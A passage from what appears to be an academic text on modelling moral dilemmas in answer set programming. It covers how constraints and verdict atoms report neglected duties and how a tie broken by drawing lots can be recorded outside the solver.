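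Neither method finds the sham charity, because a hard constraint removes it, or Sophie's refusal, because the choice rule doesn't include it. To report them, the programmer has to include both as options and represent the objections to them with verdict atoms.

Tummala and Inclezan argue that soft constraints would make it difficult to identify which rules were violated. This is true if the program outputs only costs, but the `unfulfilled` atoms already identify each neglected duty. The planning program by Shams and colleagues likewise derives a `violated` atom for every broken norm, and the atom includes the time when somebody triggered the norm.

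The reason for breaking a tie in a particular way is harder to recover. If Sophie draws lots, the draw happens after the solver finishes, so no answer set can include it. The answer set in which she chooses her son shows a fulfilled duty to him and an unfulfilled one to her daughter, and a reader could easily conclude that the program ranked his claim higher. To prevent this, the software that carries out the draw has to record which options were tied and how it chose between them.
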